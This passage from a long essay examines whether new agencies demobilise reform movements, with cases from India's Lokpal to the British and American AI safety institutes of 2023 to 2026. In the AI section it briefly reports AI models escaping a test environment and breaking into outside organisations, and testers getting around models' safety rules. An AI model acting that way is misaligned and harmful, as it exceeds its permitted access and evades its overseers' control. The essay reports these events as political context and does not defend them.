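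A competing explanation is that the movement dissolved into party politics. Kejriwal founded his party thirteen months before the Act and more than six years before the Lokpal had any members, so the agency cannot have caused the split or the loss of the crowds. The split was also not simply the result of a concession. The immediate trigger was Parliament's failure to pass the promised law, which led Kejriwal to turn to elections.

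This reading is also incomplete, because the crowds had shrunk by December 2011, before there was a party to join. The two explanations probably apply to different stages. The promise, together with fatigue and bad publicity, thinned the crowds in late 2011, and the turn to elections drew away most of the organisers in 2012.

Whether the second stage was demobilisation depends on what counts as acting for the cause, because supporters stayed active for several years but increasingly for the party. Someone who had sat at the Ramlila Maidan in 2011 and knocked on doors for the party in 2013 was probably doing more than before. Kejriwal became chief minister of Delhi that December and resigned after 49 days, when he could not introduce a Jan Lokpal bill in the city's assembly. In 2015 his party won 67 of the 70 seats. By then its appeal rested heavily on cheap electricity and water, and a month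 after the victory it removed the retired admiral who served as its internal Lokpal.

The Act did divide the two leaders, as Meyer expects a partial concession to do. Hazare welcomed it and ended his fast, while Kejriwal dismissed it as too weak to put anyone in jail. But they had already been working apart for over a year, so the Act did much less harm than it would have done by splitting an active coalition.

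### Five years without members

The Act came into force in January 2014. After the national election that May, no opposition party had a tenth of the seats in the lower house, the customary minimum for an official leader of the opposition, so that leader's place on the selection committee was empty. PRS Legislative Research's *The Lokpal and Lokayuktas and other related Law (Amendment) Bill, 2014* describes the government's proposal to give the place to the leader of the largest opposition party. The government introduced this amendment in December 2014, but Parliament never passed it.

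The vacancy on the selection committee was a poor excuse for waiting, because the Act provided that a vacancy did not by itself make an appointment invalid. Common Cause, an organisation that brings public-interest lawsuits, made that argument to the Supreme Court. In April 2017 the Court agreed that the law was workable as it stood and saw no justification for delaying it. The government still appointed nobody, so Common Cause went back to the Court and accused it of contempt. In January 2019 the Court told the committee searching for candidates to propose names by the end of February. The first chairperson and eight members took office in March, weeks before the next national election.

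Transparency campaigners, including members of the group that had written the rival bill, kept up the pressure outside court. They used right-to-information requests to find out when the selection committee had met, and criticised the government's control of the process. A few lawyers and researchers secured nine appointments without drawing crowds, though it took them about five years. In 2011 the crowds had extracted a parliamentary resolution in less than two weeks.

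Hazare tried to bring the crowds back with two week-long fasts. He held the first at Delhi's Ramlila Maidan in March 2018, demanding the Lokpal appointments and better prices for farmers. Reporters described a far smaller crowd than he had drawn to the same ground in 2011. He held the second in Ralegan Siddhi early in 2019. Both fasts ended with assurances from politicians.

The empty Lokpal was a highly visible failure, but it did not mobilise people as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's failures had. One reason may be that the Lokpal was not yet taking complaints, so, unlike the American commission, it had not mishandled anyone's case. Politics had also changed. Voters had removed the government that the protests targeted, and its successor, under Narendra Modi, had campaigned against corruption. Many of the 2011 protesters had probably voted for him, and the organisers who might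 have led a new campaign were governing Delhi.

Even so, the Act itself may have kept people quiet. A supporter who vaguely remembered that Parliament had passed the law would have had little reason to check whether anyone worked at the Lokpal. No poll establishes how many Indians assumed the Lokpal was operating, and the other explanations do not depend on this.

### The Lokpal at work

The Lokpal has had members since 2019, but few people have used it. The Pioneer's *Lokpal logs 389 corruption complaints in 2025-26* (2026) reports figures that a minister gave Parliament in March 2026, the last month of India's 2025-26 financial year.

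| Year | Complaints registered | Complaints disposed of |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 166 | 161 |
| 2024–25 | 292 | 260 |
| 2025–26 (to February) | 389 | 336 |

The chairperson, A. M. Khanwilkar, called the increase in complaints a "reflection of increased citizen engagement", according to Outlook India's *Corruption Complaints Have Risen Steadily Over the Past Two Years* (2026). A few months earlier, The Wire's *Drastic decrease in complaints received by Lokpal* had drawn the opposite conclusion, because it started from 2,469 complaints in 2022–23. The two series almost certainly count different things. The Lokpal's table for 2023–24 covers only complaints in the prescribed format, and The Wire's larger figure probably includes letters that were not in that format. Both counts are very small for a country of 1.4 billion people. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission received far more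 complaints in its first year, though it dealt with private employers and with a kind of harm that victims notice more easily.

The complaints also rarely concern the powerful people the protesters had in mind. Of the 166 in 2023–24, at most four were against ministers or members of parliament. Another 47 were about state officials. The Lokpal generally has no jurisdiction over them, even though many Indians encounter corruption in police stations and land offices, which the states run. The Lokpal closed 88 complaints that year because it had no jurisdiction and 51 because it found no merit in them.

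By late 2025 the Lokpal had ordered 289 preliminary inquiries since it began and had authorised seven prosecutions, or about one for every forty inquiries. Its monthly return for February 2025 shows only seven preliminary inquiries, five investigations and one authorised prosecution. ThePrint reviewed 620 final orders and found only two prominent politicians who had faced an inquiry, both from opposition parties. The low number of prosecutions gives campaigners few successes to cite, but it does not prove that the Lokpal is timid, because many complaints may be groundless.

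The Lokpal is still not fully staffed. In March 2025 a parliamentary committee asked the government to set up the inquiry and prosecution wings within six months, according to The Week's *Take steps to form Lokpal's inquiry prosecution wings within 6 months* (2025). In December the committee found the work incomplete and repeated its request, according to The Pioneer's *Panel seeks action on pending Lokpal wings*. The Wire's *Parliamentary panel asks Lokpal to clarify status of its inquiry prosecution wings* reports that in March 2026 the CBI was still conducting the prosecutions, although the prosecution wing had existed on paper since June 2025. It also reports that the inquiry wing had 70 approved posts but no director or staff of its own, and that 24 of the 65 posts in the Lokpal's secretariat were vacant.

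Late in 2025 the Lokpal invited bids for seven BMW cars at about seven million rupees each, then cancelled the purchase in December after activists and opposition parties objected. In January 2026 it marked its anniversary modestly, citing budgetary control. By then, no annual report had reached Parliament for three years, which makes the Lokpal harder for outside groups to monitor.

Criticism of the Lokpal now comes mostly from parliamentary committees, journalists and commentators. Tewari (2026) argued in *Lokpal Must Act, Not Just Wait* that it should be able to open inquiries without a complaint, because the people who know about a corrupt deal often profit from it or fear retaliation. The activists' 2011 draft included that power.

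Hazare, who turned 89 in June 2026, has continued to threaten fasts, but over matters in his home state of Maharashtra rather than the national Lokpal. He announced one for January 2026 because the state had not put its new ombudsman law into effect. Hindustan Times' *Why activist Anna Hazare has announced fast unto death, starting next month* (2025) reports that the chief minister's office then promised to implement it within three months. In June 2026 he threatened another, over state rules that tripled the fee for a right-to-information request and limited each request to 150 words. ETV Bharat's *Anna Hazare Sticks To Stand Against New RTI Rules* (2026) reports that the state's chief information commissioner responded by travelling to see him and holding detailed talks. Hazare can evidently still get officials to negotiate, as he did in 2011.

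## Experiments and comparisons across many cases

Nobody can observe what any of the six historical campaigns would have done without the new agency, so researchers have turned to experiments and to comparisons of many cases. In the experiments, they tell randomly chosen people about a partial measure and compare their opinions with those of people who were not told. In the other studies, they compare many similar cases with and without an official response. Both kinds of study test parts of the claim, such as whether a small concession makes people want less from government, but neither follows a movement before and after it wins a regulator.

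### The public as a thermostat

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the American public to the device that controls a heating system. When policy is below the level people prefer, they ask for more. As policy approaches that level they ask for less, and if it overshoots they want government to cut back. In the version that matters here, the formula is:

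*demand for more policy = preferred level of policy − perceived level of policy*

Wlezien's equation subtracts the actual level of policy from the level people want. But he notes that people asked in a survey whether government does too little compare what they want with the "actual (or perceived)" level. If they are wrong about what government does, their demand will be wrong too.

Suppose people rate the strictness of pollution control from 0 to 100, and they want 70. At first the true level is 20, and they know it. Congress then passes a law that raises the true level to 25, but the publicity convinces people that it is now 50.

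| | Before the law | After the law, as people believe | After the law, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred level | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Level of policy | 20 | 50 | 25 |
| Gap | 50 | 20 | 45 |

Demand falls from 50 to 20, while the real gap is still 45. Of that 30-point fall, 5 points come from real progress and 25 from people overestimating the law. This is a numerical example of Edelman's symbolic reassurance. In the model, the effect would end as soon as people learned the true figure, and demand would return to 45.

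A poll that recorded only the fall in demand to 20 could not show that anyone had been misled, because demand would also be 20 if people knew the true level was 25 but now wanted only 45. To distinguish these explanations, a pollster would have to ask people what they thought the law did.

### How well people track what government does

Wlezien tested the model on federal budgets, which provide a yearly measure of policy. Since 1973, a regular national survey had asked Americans whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on defence, the environment and other areas. He subtracted the percentage who said "too much" from the percentage who said "too little" to get net support for more spending. He then compared changes in net support with changes in appropriations, the money Congress votes for each purpose, from 1977 to 1991.

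Public opinion responded closely to defence spending. When defence appropriations rose by 1 per cent after inflation, net support for more defence spending fell by about 2.7 points, allowing for changes in how Americans felt about the Soviet Union. Wlezien's model accounted for 84 per cent of the yearly changes in net support, although he had only 15 years of data. The response was similar among more and less educated people.

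Wlezien found no public response to environmental appropriations. People responded weakly to total appropriations for five social programmes (the environment, cities, health, welfare and education). A 1 per cent rise in that total lowered net support by about 0.18 points, and better-educated people responded more. He attributes this to news coverage, which regularly includes the defence budget but not the budgets of particular social programmes, so people learn only in general terms that government is doing more or less.

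Two other results bear on symbolic reassurance. People responded to appropriations and not separately to later spending. Most of the response to a year's defence budget appeared in polls taken just after Congress decided on it, before the money could have changed much. The public therefore adjusted its demand when it heard about a decision rather than when it saw results. People were mostly right to do so here, because money that Congress appropriates usually gets spent, but a law that creates an agency is a less reliable guide to what will follow.

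Demand for defence spending also recovered. On Wlezien's estimates, if the defence budget had stayed constant after inflation and feelings about the Soviet Union had not changed, net support for more spending would have risen by about 11.5 points in a year. Keeping demand steady would have required a real increase of about 4.3 per cent every year. If people react to regulation in the same way, creating an agency would lower demand for regulation once, and demand would then recover unless the agency kept doing more.

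In *What moves (spending) mood?*, Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025) extended the analysis to 2019 for education, the environment, health and welfare. They again found that people responded mostly to total social spending rather than to spending in the particular area. Net support for more spending was also about three points lower under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones, regardless of the budget. Some people seem to assume that a Democratic government is doing more and so demand less, though they may also be reacting to laws and orders that budget figures leave out.

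That shortcut works only where the parties differ. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* finds no thermostatic response to a change of party on nonpartisan issues, because people expect the same policy from both sides. On such an issue, people would have to learn about a new agency from some other source.

News coverage is the most likely source of the public's information about policy. In the Niskanen Center interview *How does the public move right when policy moves left*, Wlezien and his colleague Stuart Soroka report that television and newspapers give a good signal of which way national policy is heading, and that the public as a whole responds to it, not just the best informed. But people can learn which way policy is moving much more easily than how far. Someone who hears that Congress has created a pollution agency correctly learns that regulation is increasing, and may still badly overestimate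 the agency's powers.

This research makes symbolic reassurance plausible on issues that people don't follow closely, such as the environment. It does not show that reassurance happens often, because people who hardly notice changes in environmental policy may not notice a new agency either. Budgets are also easier to track than regulation, because no official figure measures how strict regulation is.

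### When industry acts first

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, come closest to an experimental test of a partial concession. They asked whether companies could head off strict environmental laws by making modest improvements voluntarily. They ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that demand such laws. The Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, helped with the study of activists.

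Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. A plausible reason is that if some companies refuse to join, a law is still needed to deal with them, but once every company has joined, opponents of regulation can say that the industry has dealt with the problem.

A weak regulator resembles a modest programme that every company has joined, because its remit normally covers a whole industry even if it can do very little to any company in it. If people judge a measure partly by how many companies it covers, a weak agency with a broad remit could reduce support for a strong law. This extrapolates from experiments on companies' efforts to restrain themselves, however, and an agency that can only study a problem may not restrain anybody.

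The result for activists is the most surprising, because Edelman did not expect organised and well-informed people to be so easily satisfied. The result for officials matters because a campaign can fail even though its supporters remain as active as before, if a voluntary programme persuades the people who write the rules. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that researchers have focused on lobbying and neglected voluntary programmes as a source of corporate power, though they also see limits to the strategy.

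These falls in support may be reasonable. A company that voluntarily reduces pollution leaves less for a law to do, so the thermostatic model predicts lower demand for regulation even among people who know exactly what the company has done. Measuring only support for regulation therefore cannot show whether people overestimated what the companies had done.

The experiment measured stated support, which takes far less time to give than marching or lobbying. Someone whose support drops from strong to moderate may stop going to meetings altogether, or may never have gone to any. Statistical studies of environmental protest count what people do, but researchers cannot assign regulations at random.

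A company pledge also differs from an agency in ways that could matter to a movement. People can file complaints with an agency, as thousands of workers did with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or sue it for missing a deadline, as the Sierra Club could sue the Environmental Protection Agency. A pledge offers neither option. An agency can therefore give people new ways to act as well as a reason to relax, and the experiment covers only the second possibility. A survey also leaves campaigners little time to reply, whereas in practice Audubon's staff would probably write to their supporters to explain why the industry's steps were too small.

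### Household effort and gentle policies

Two other lines of research, both on climate policy, test whether small measures reduce support for stronger ones. In *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy when sufficient progress is perceived*, Seth Werfel (2017) ran survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan, where many households had saved electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Participants randomly chosen to report their energy-saving actions were then less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the difference was larger among those who had done more.

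Both groups had presumably saved about the same amount of electricity, so the experiment changed only what people had in mind when they answered, which largely separates the effect of perceived progress from that of real progress. But Werfel also found signs that the reminder made energy and the environment seem less important as issues. In the thermostatic model, this means people may have lowered the level of policy they wanted as well as raising their estimate of what was already happening.

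That finding has not held up consistently. Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, found that focusing on personal sustainable behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy and could increase it. The result might go either way because someone who lists the lights she has switched off may conclude that she has done her share, or that she is the kind of person who cares about the climate and ought to support a tax. Household action is therefore weak evidence for the claim about regulators, and the difference between a household and a government makes it weaker still.

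David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, studied a mild government policy, a green energy default, which gives households renewable electricity unless they ask for something else. The default costs people little and reduces emissions much less than a substantial carbon tax would. In six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking, introducing the default lowered support for the tax. The researchers suggest that it gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost.

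The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants how little the default would achieve, and support for the default did not fall. The thermostatic model predicts this result when people learn that policy stands at 25 rather than 50. The result also suggests that a movement could accept a weak agency without losing support for a strong one, if it keeps telling people how weak the agency is. But a campaign has to compete with the agency's own publicity, whereas participants in an experiment read whatever the researcher shows them.

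### Public inquiries and the long grass

British governments often respond to a disaster or scandal by appointing a public inquiry, and critics often accuse them of kicking the matter into the long grass, where people will forget it. An inquiry is close to a body without decision powers, since its task is to investigate and report. Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2007), in *Scything the grass*, tested the accusation on 40 events between 1984 and 2003. Ministers appointed an inquiry into 18 of them, such as the Southall rail crash of 1997. For the other 22, somebody had called for an inquiry in the national press but ministers appointed none.

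For each event, he counted articles in two serious newspapers over the following eight weeks, in four two-week periods. He checked each article because a search for the Hillsborough stadium disaster, for example, also found football reports that mentioned it only in passing. Coverage fell steeply in both groups, but not significantly faster after ministers had appointed an inquiry.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan's first analysis seemed to confirm the accusation. Coverage of the events with inquiries dropped faster than coverage of the others, though only between the first period and the second. But ministers tend to appoint inquiries into the biggest stories, which have the most coverage to lose. Across all 40 events, the correlation between the initial amount of coverage and the first drop was 0.92. When he changed the comparison group to events that had started with more coverage, the apparent effect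 of the inquiries disappeared. He thinks politicians, journalists and academics believe that inquiries kick issues into the long grass because they credit the inquiry with a decline that would have happened anyway, which is the mistake Campbell warned about in his discussion of peaks.

Even after matching, events with inquiries began with an average of 56 articles per newspaper per week, against 36 for the others. That difference would make inquiries look more calming than they were, so it strengthens the negative result. The small number of events is a more serious problem, because a study with 18 inquiries can easily miss an effect of moderate size.

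The study also covers a short period and measures only news coverage. Ministers appointed eight of the 18 inquiries within a day of the event, so the results mostly describe the first weeks of a crisis, when reporters are still working on the story. Families of disaster victims may campaign for years after most reporters have left, and a count of articles would miss them. Inquiries are also temporary, and their reports give newspapers and campaigners an occasion to return to the subject. A permanent agency may never provide such an obvious occasion.

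*If They Get It Right* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2006) reported two online experiments, with a total of 474 British citizens, that tested whether inquiries affect public opinion. Participants did not hold a minister less responsible for a failure when he had promptly appointed an inquiry into it. The results did not support some scholars' argument that appointing an inquiry makes a minister look innocent because he appears to share the public's concern.

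He also expected people to find an inquiry's report more credible than a politician's speech with equivalent wording, because judges and other independent figures usually run inquiries. The results did not support that either, and whether people found an inquiry credible depended on whether they could accept its conclusions. This counts against a simple version of symbolic reassurance, in which any official body calms people just by existing. A subtler version remains possible, since someone can blame a minister for a rail crash and still feel that the railways are now in safer hands.

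The inquiry studies and the voluntary programme experiment do not necessarily conflict. Companies that reduce pollution have done something about the problem, and people want less regulation as a result. An inquiry is only meant to find out what went wrong, so it may not convince people that government protects them any better. If this explains the difference, an agency that studies a problem should reassure people less than one that appears to be fixing it, even if the second achieves very little. But the studies measured different things (support for regulation, newspaper coverage and blame), so this explanation is a guess.

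### Women's policy agencies

Research on women's policy agencies studies permanent bodies and the movements that wanted them. Women's movements had demanded government action on discrimination, violence, abortion and childcare. In the late twentieth century, many governments responded by opening offices for women's rights, ranging from small advisory units to full ministries. Mazur and McBride's *State Feminism since the 1980s* explains that scholars first used "state feminism" loosely, for a range of government activities concerned with women. An international group of researchers, the Research Network on Gender Politics and the State, then defined it precisely enough to study whether, how and why such agencies form alliances with women's movements.

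Dorothy McBride and Amy Mazur's *The Politics of State Feminism* (2010) combines the network's results from 130 policy debates in 13 Western democracies. The debates covered job training, abortion, prostitution, political representation and, for each country, one other prominent issue. Treating each debate as a separate case matters because an agency may help a movement on job training but ignore it on abortion.

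The researchers coded the outcome of each debate by whether women who spoke for the movement took part in the decision and whether the policy matched what the movement wanted.

| | Policy matched the movement's goals | Policy did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Women took part in the decision | Dual response | Co-optation |
| Women did not take part | Pre-emption | No response |

The categories come from Gamson's distinction between acceptance and policy gains. "Co-optation" has a narrower meaning here than usual in arguments about movements. It means that women had a seat but did not get the policy, so a movement that lost a debate this way and then organised a larger protest would still count as co-opted.

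The network also placed each agency in one of four categories. An insider agency supported the movement's goals and got its view of the issue into the debate. A marginal agency supported those goals but did not change the debate. A non-feminist agency took an active part without supporting the movement, and a symbolic agency did neither.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, though not a women's agency, shows how the coding works. It would have counted as non-feminist when it approved separate job columns for men and women. After the National Organization for Women campaigned against the policy and the commission reversed it, the commission was much closer to an insider. An active movement may therefore be part of the reason an agency is helpful.

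Agencies in the study fell into all four categories. Some were effective allies of the movement, while others existed in little more than name. That variety is evidence against any general rule that agencies help their movements or absorb them. It also makes why agencies differ more interesting than their average effect, since a movement usually has some influence over the kind of agency it gets.

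The coding cannot show whether the movement demobilised. It records who took part in a decision and what the decision was, but not how many women later joined organisations, gave money or marched. A movement could win a dual response and then dissolve without the coding recording it. It is also hard to tell whether a helpful agency led to a favourable policy, because a strong movement may obtain both even if the agency contributed nothing to the policy.

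Such a movement also contains groups with different interests. Studies of developing countries and new democracies have documented wide differences of class and ethnicity among women, so an agency's policies are likely to benefit some women and not others. An agency might satisfy the professional women who deal with it while poorer women still have good reason to protest. Counting the movement as one actor would hide this split, which is the kind Meyer expects a partial concession to produce.

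Bereni and Revillard (2018), in *Movement Institutions*, question whether the agency and the movement are separate. Using the French case, they argue that women's policy agencies can act as "movement institutions", government offices in which protest is part of the routine. This goes further than Meyer's idea of agencies as habitats for individual activists, because the office itself carries on part of the protest. If they are right, a researcher who counts only marches and outside organisations will underestimate how much advocacy continues after an agency opens. However, the officials who do this work still depend on the government for their budgets and jobs, unlike independent organisations.

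## AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 the British and American governments each opened an AI safety institute, a government body to test and study the most advanced AI models. Neither institute had the power to block a model's release or fine its developer. The British government later promised a law with binding requirements, but by the end of 2026 it had not introduced one. Campaigners for such rules kept campaigning, and they had far more support in Parliament in 2026 than in 2023, though by then people also had new reasons to be alarmed by AI systems.

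### What people asked for in 2023

In the months after OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, the pressure for AI regulation came mostly from researchers, policy organisations and some company executives. Hardly anyone marched for it in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's latest model. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop, and they asked for new regulatory authorities, outside audits and liability for harm. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, recalls that by late May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was testifying before Congress and warning of human extinction. Altman told senators that he would support an agency to license the most powerful models.

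Two campaign groups also started that year. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands, wanted an international halt to the most advanced AI development, and ControlAI, a British non-profit, focused on politicians. Policy organisations meanwhile saw a chance to win lasting rules. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) reports that the measures under discussion went as far as restricting large training runs by default. All of these groups had asked for much more than a testing institute.

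### What the governments created

Early in 2023, Britain announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. That November it hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave the institute the job of evaluating and testing new types of AI and researching how to keep people safe. The American institute opened inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. About a year later, the Center for AI Policy complained in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* that Congress had not formally authorised the American institute.

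The British institute was soon much larger than the American one. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts the British budget at about £66 million a year. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the American one at $10 million, about one-eighth as much, and calls it tiny.

| | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Testing models, safety research | Testing models, voluntary standards |
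| Yearly budget | About £66 million | $10 million |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers |
| Power to delay or forbid a release | None | None |
| Name from 2025 | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

The British institute tested models by agreement with their developers, and this access proved fragile. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a few organisations to test Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. By September newspapers were reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The institute wrote that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test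 latest AI models, minister says*. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, and in October they announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A legal right of access could have made testing a condition of releasing a model in Britain, though it would not have forced an American company to release one there.

The institute did get companies to change some things. The government said in a written answer of March 2026 (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) that, before releasing their models, developers had fixed many vulnerabilities the institute found. The institute's first public report on trends, in December 2025, also described better safeguards. Its testers had needed only minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules, but several hours with a later generation. Those improvements were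 voluntary, and a government that sees companies cooperating may feel less need to compel them.

### New names and a change of purpose

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, although the government had pledged in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. In UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute*, a minister announced a new team on criminal misuse that would work with the Home Office. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute linked the change to a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and warned that AI systems were themselves a security risk.

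The institute kept the same powers under its new name and continued to test for the most severe dangers. The change therefore took little away from people who worried about losing control of AI, but those who worried about discrimination lost a public body that had promised to study it. Meyer's point about partial concessions applies here, since the government now satisfied one part of the coalition better than another.

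The American institute, which some advocates had wanted as a first step towards regulation, changed more. In mid-2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and, Kraus reports, told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

By October 2026 the American institute had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Associated Press reported in November that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the staff to report to it informally.

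The centre still issued guidance. On 16 October it and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) act outside their instructions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that companies should, for example, expect agents to find and exploit gaps in their controls. But the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models performed, which outsiders need to criticise a company.

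Some organisations did defend the American institute. The Center for AI Policy and researchers at the Brookings Institution asked Congress to secure its future, and in 2026 members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped. A programme manager at the Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists founded, argued for nonpartisan experts in such posts. But OpenAI had also asked for more money for the agency. Support from a company that the agency is supposed to check may mean that the company wants serious testing, or only that it does not fear a body that cannot stop a release.

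### The campaign after the institutes opened

PauseAI's street protests started small, with press reports describing only a handful of protesters outside a talk by Altman in London in May 2023. About 60 people protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, and a couple of hundred marched to the offices of several AI companies in February 2026, in a protest PauseAI organised with another group. These rough counts of separate events don't suggest a decline after the institute opened. All the protests were far smaller than those of earlier campaigns. So few people were protesting in 2023 that participation could hardly have fallen, and the question is whether it would have grown faster without the institute.

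A May 2025 petition asking Parliament to give the institute legal authority to evaluate models before they went on sale attracted very little interest. An early copy of Parallel Parliament's page for it, *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025), shows 15 signatures, while a petition to ban generative AI in creative work had 3,199. Creative workers had an obvious personal stake in that ban, whereas most people had probably never heard of the institute.

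Opinion polls show no sign that the public felt reassured. In December 2025 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told Parliament that 72 per cent of people would feel more comfortable with AI if it were properly regulated, citing research by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The figure was 62 per cent in an earlier round of the same research, conducted before the AI Safety Institute existed. ChatGPT spread widely between the two rounds, which may explain the rise. Supporting regulation in a poll also does not mean that someone will join a campaign for it.

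ControlAI lobbied members of Parliament one by one, and by the end of 2025 more than 100 MPs and members of the House of Lords had supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. In August 2025 PauseAI organised a letter in which 60 parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the voluntary promises that AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They said Google had released a model without publishing enough about its safety tests.

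In September 2026 the parliamentary campaign turned to seeking a ban on artificial superintelligence. On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to prohibit any AI system able to seriously damage national security because it can displace or get around human authorities, which is how the bill defines superintelligence. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. They included 15 former ministers, and the government refused their request, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

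Farmers in the railroad campaign had similarly gone from asking for supervision to asking for public ownership. In this case, however, people had already called for a halt to AI development in 2023, and by 2026 they had persuaded dozens of politicians to join them.

The incidents of 2026 probably helped the campaign more than anything the institute did or failed to do. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. In September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned with a warning about extinction. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, called the public outcry over the resignation a prime opportunity to start working towards a ban.

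The same thing happened in the United States, where the institute had become much weaker. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in both countries. The American one, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would also stop AI development more generally until the country had safety regulations. If a well-funded institute calmed campaigners and a neglected one provoked them, the two countries should have diverged. They did not do so noticeably in 2026, though incidents on this scale could have hidden a modest difference.

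### Researchers who went inside

Each institute recruited well-known people who had warned about the dangers of AI. In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth published an essay urging governments to slow the race towards what he called God-like AI. Two months later the British government appointed him to chair the taskforce that became the British institute. Paul Christiano, who had founded an independent research group that tested models for dangerous abilities, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024.

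This was co-optation only in a loose sense. Hogarth and Christiano were influential, but they had not been organising a mass campaign, and PauseAI and ControlAI kept their own leaders. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had signed the pause letter, joined the British taskforce's advisory board and still signed a public call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence. A salaried official would find it much harder than an adviser to sign such a statement.

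Government money may quiet advocates more widely. The British institute's alignment project will distribute up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI controllable. The physicists of the late 1940s came to depend on government research money as their movement faded. But the institute's grants pay for research rather than campaigning, and private donors support much of the field, so dependence on the institute is so far more a possible cause of silence than an observed one.

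Advocacy groups also had funding problems that had little to do with co-optation. The Center for AI Policy, which had lobbied Congress for both binding rules and the institute, publicly appealed for donations in 2025 to keep running.

### The bill that did not come

The Labour Party promised binding rules in its manifesto for the election of July 2024, more than seven months after the institute opened. The new government repeated the promise in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation. In a statement published by UK Parliament early in 2025, it still said it would place "binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems". The planned law would also strengthen the institute. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* adds that the institute would have become an arm's-length body, with some independence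 from ministers.

The promise then weakened. In March 2025 an MP asked about giving the institute regulatory powers, including enforcement. Feryal Clark, a junior technology minister, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government was "clear in its ambition" to legislate. In July another MP asked her whether the institute would get statutory powers. She replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, such as in a hospital or bank. By December no AI bill was planned for that session of Parliament. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), one MP called this "profoundly disappointing" and asked for a comprehensive bill and a stronger legal remit for the institute.

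Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and the incidents followed almost at once. On 7 September his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave Parliament a long update on them. He listed £115 million for two new programmes, a cyber security bill, new guidance and the institute's continuing work, but did not mention a bill on the most powerful models (Narayan 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

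A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses and several parties, called for a comprehensive AI law. It wanted stricter duties for riskier systems, a ban on some uses, and a single regulator able to enforce the rules, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*. Sobel both chaired the committee and sponsored ControlAI's bill, so the two initiatives were not wholly independent. Their demands differed because the committee was concerned with privacy and redress as well as catastrophe.

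Narayan told another committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In a speech in October he promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and planned amendments to the cyber security bill. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on AI developers.

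### How ministers used the institute

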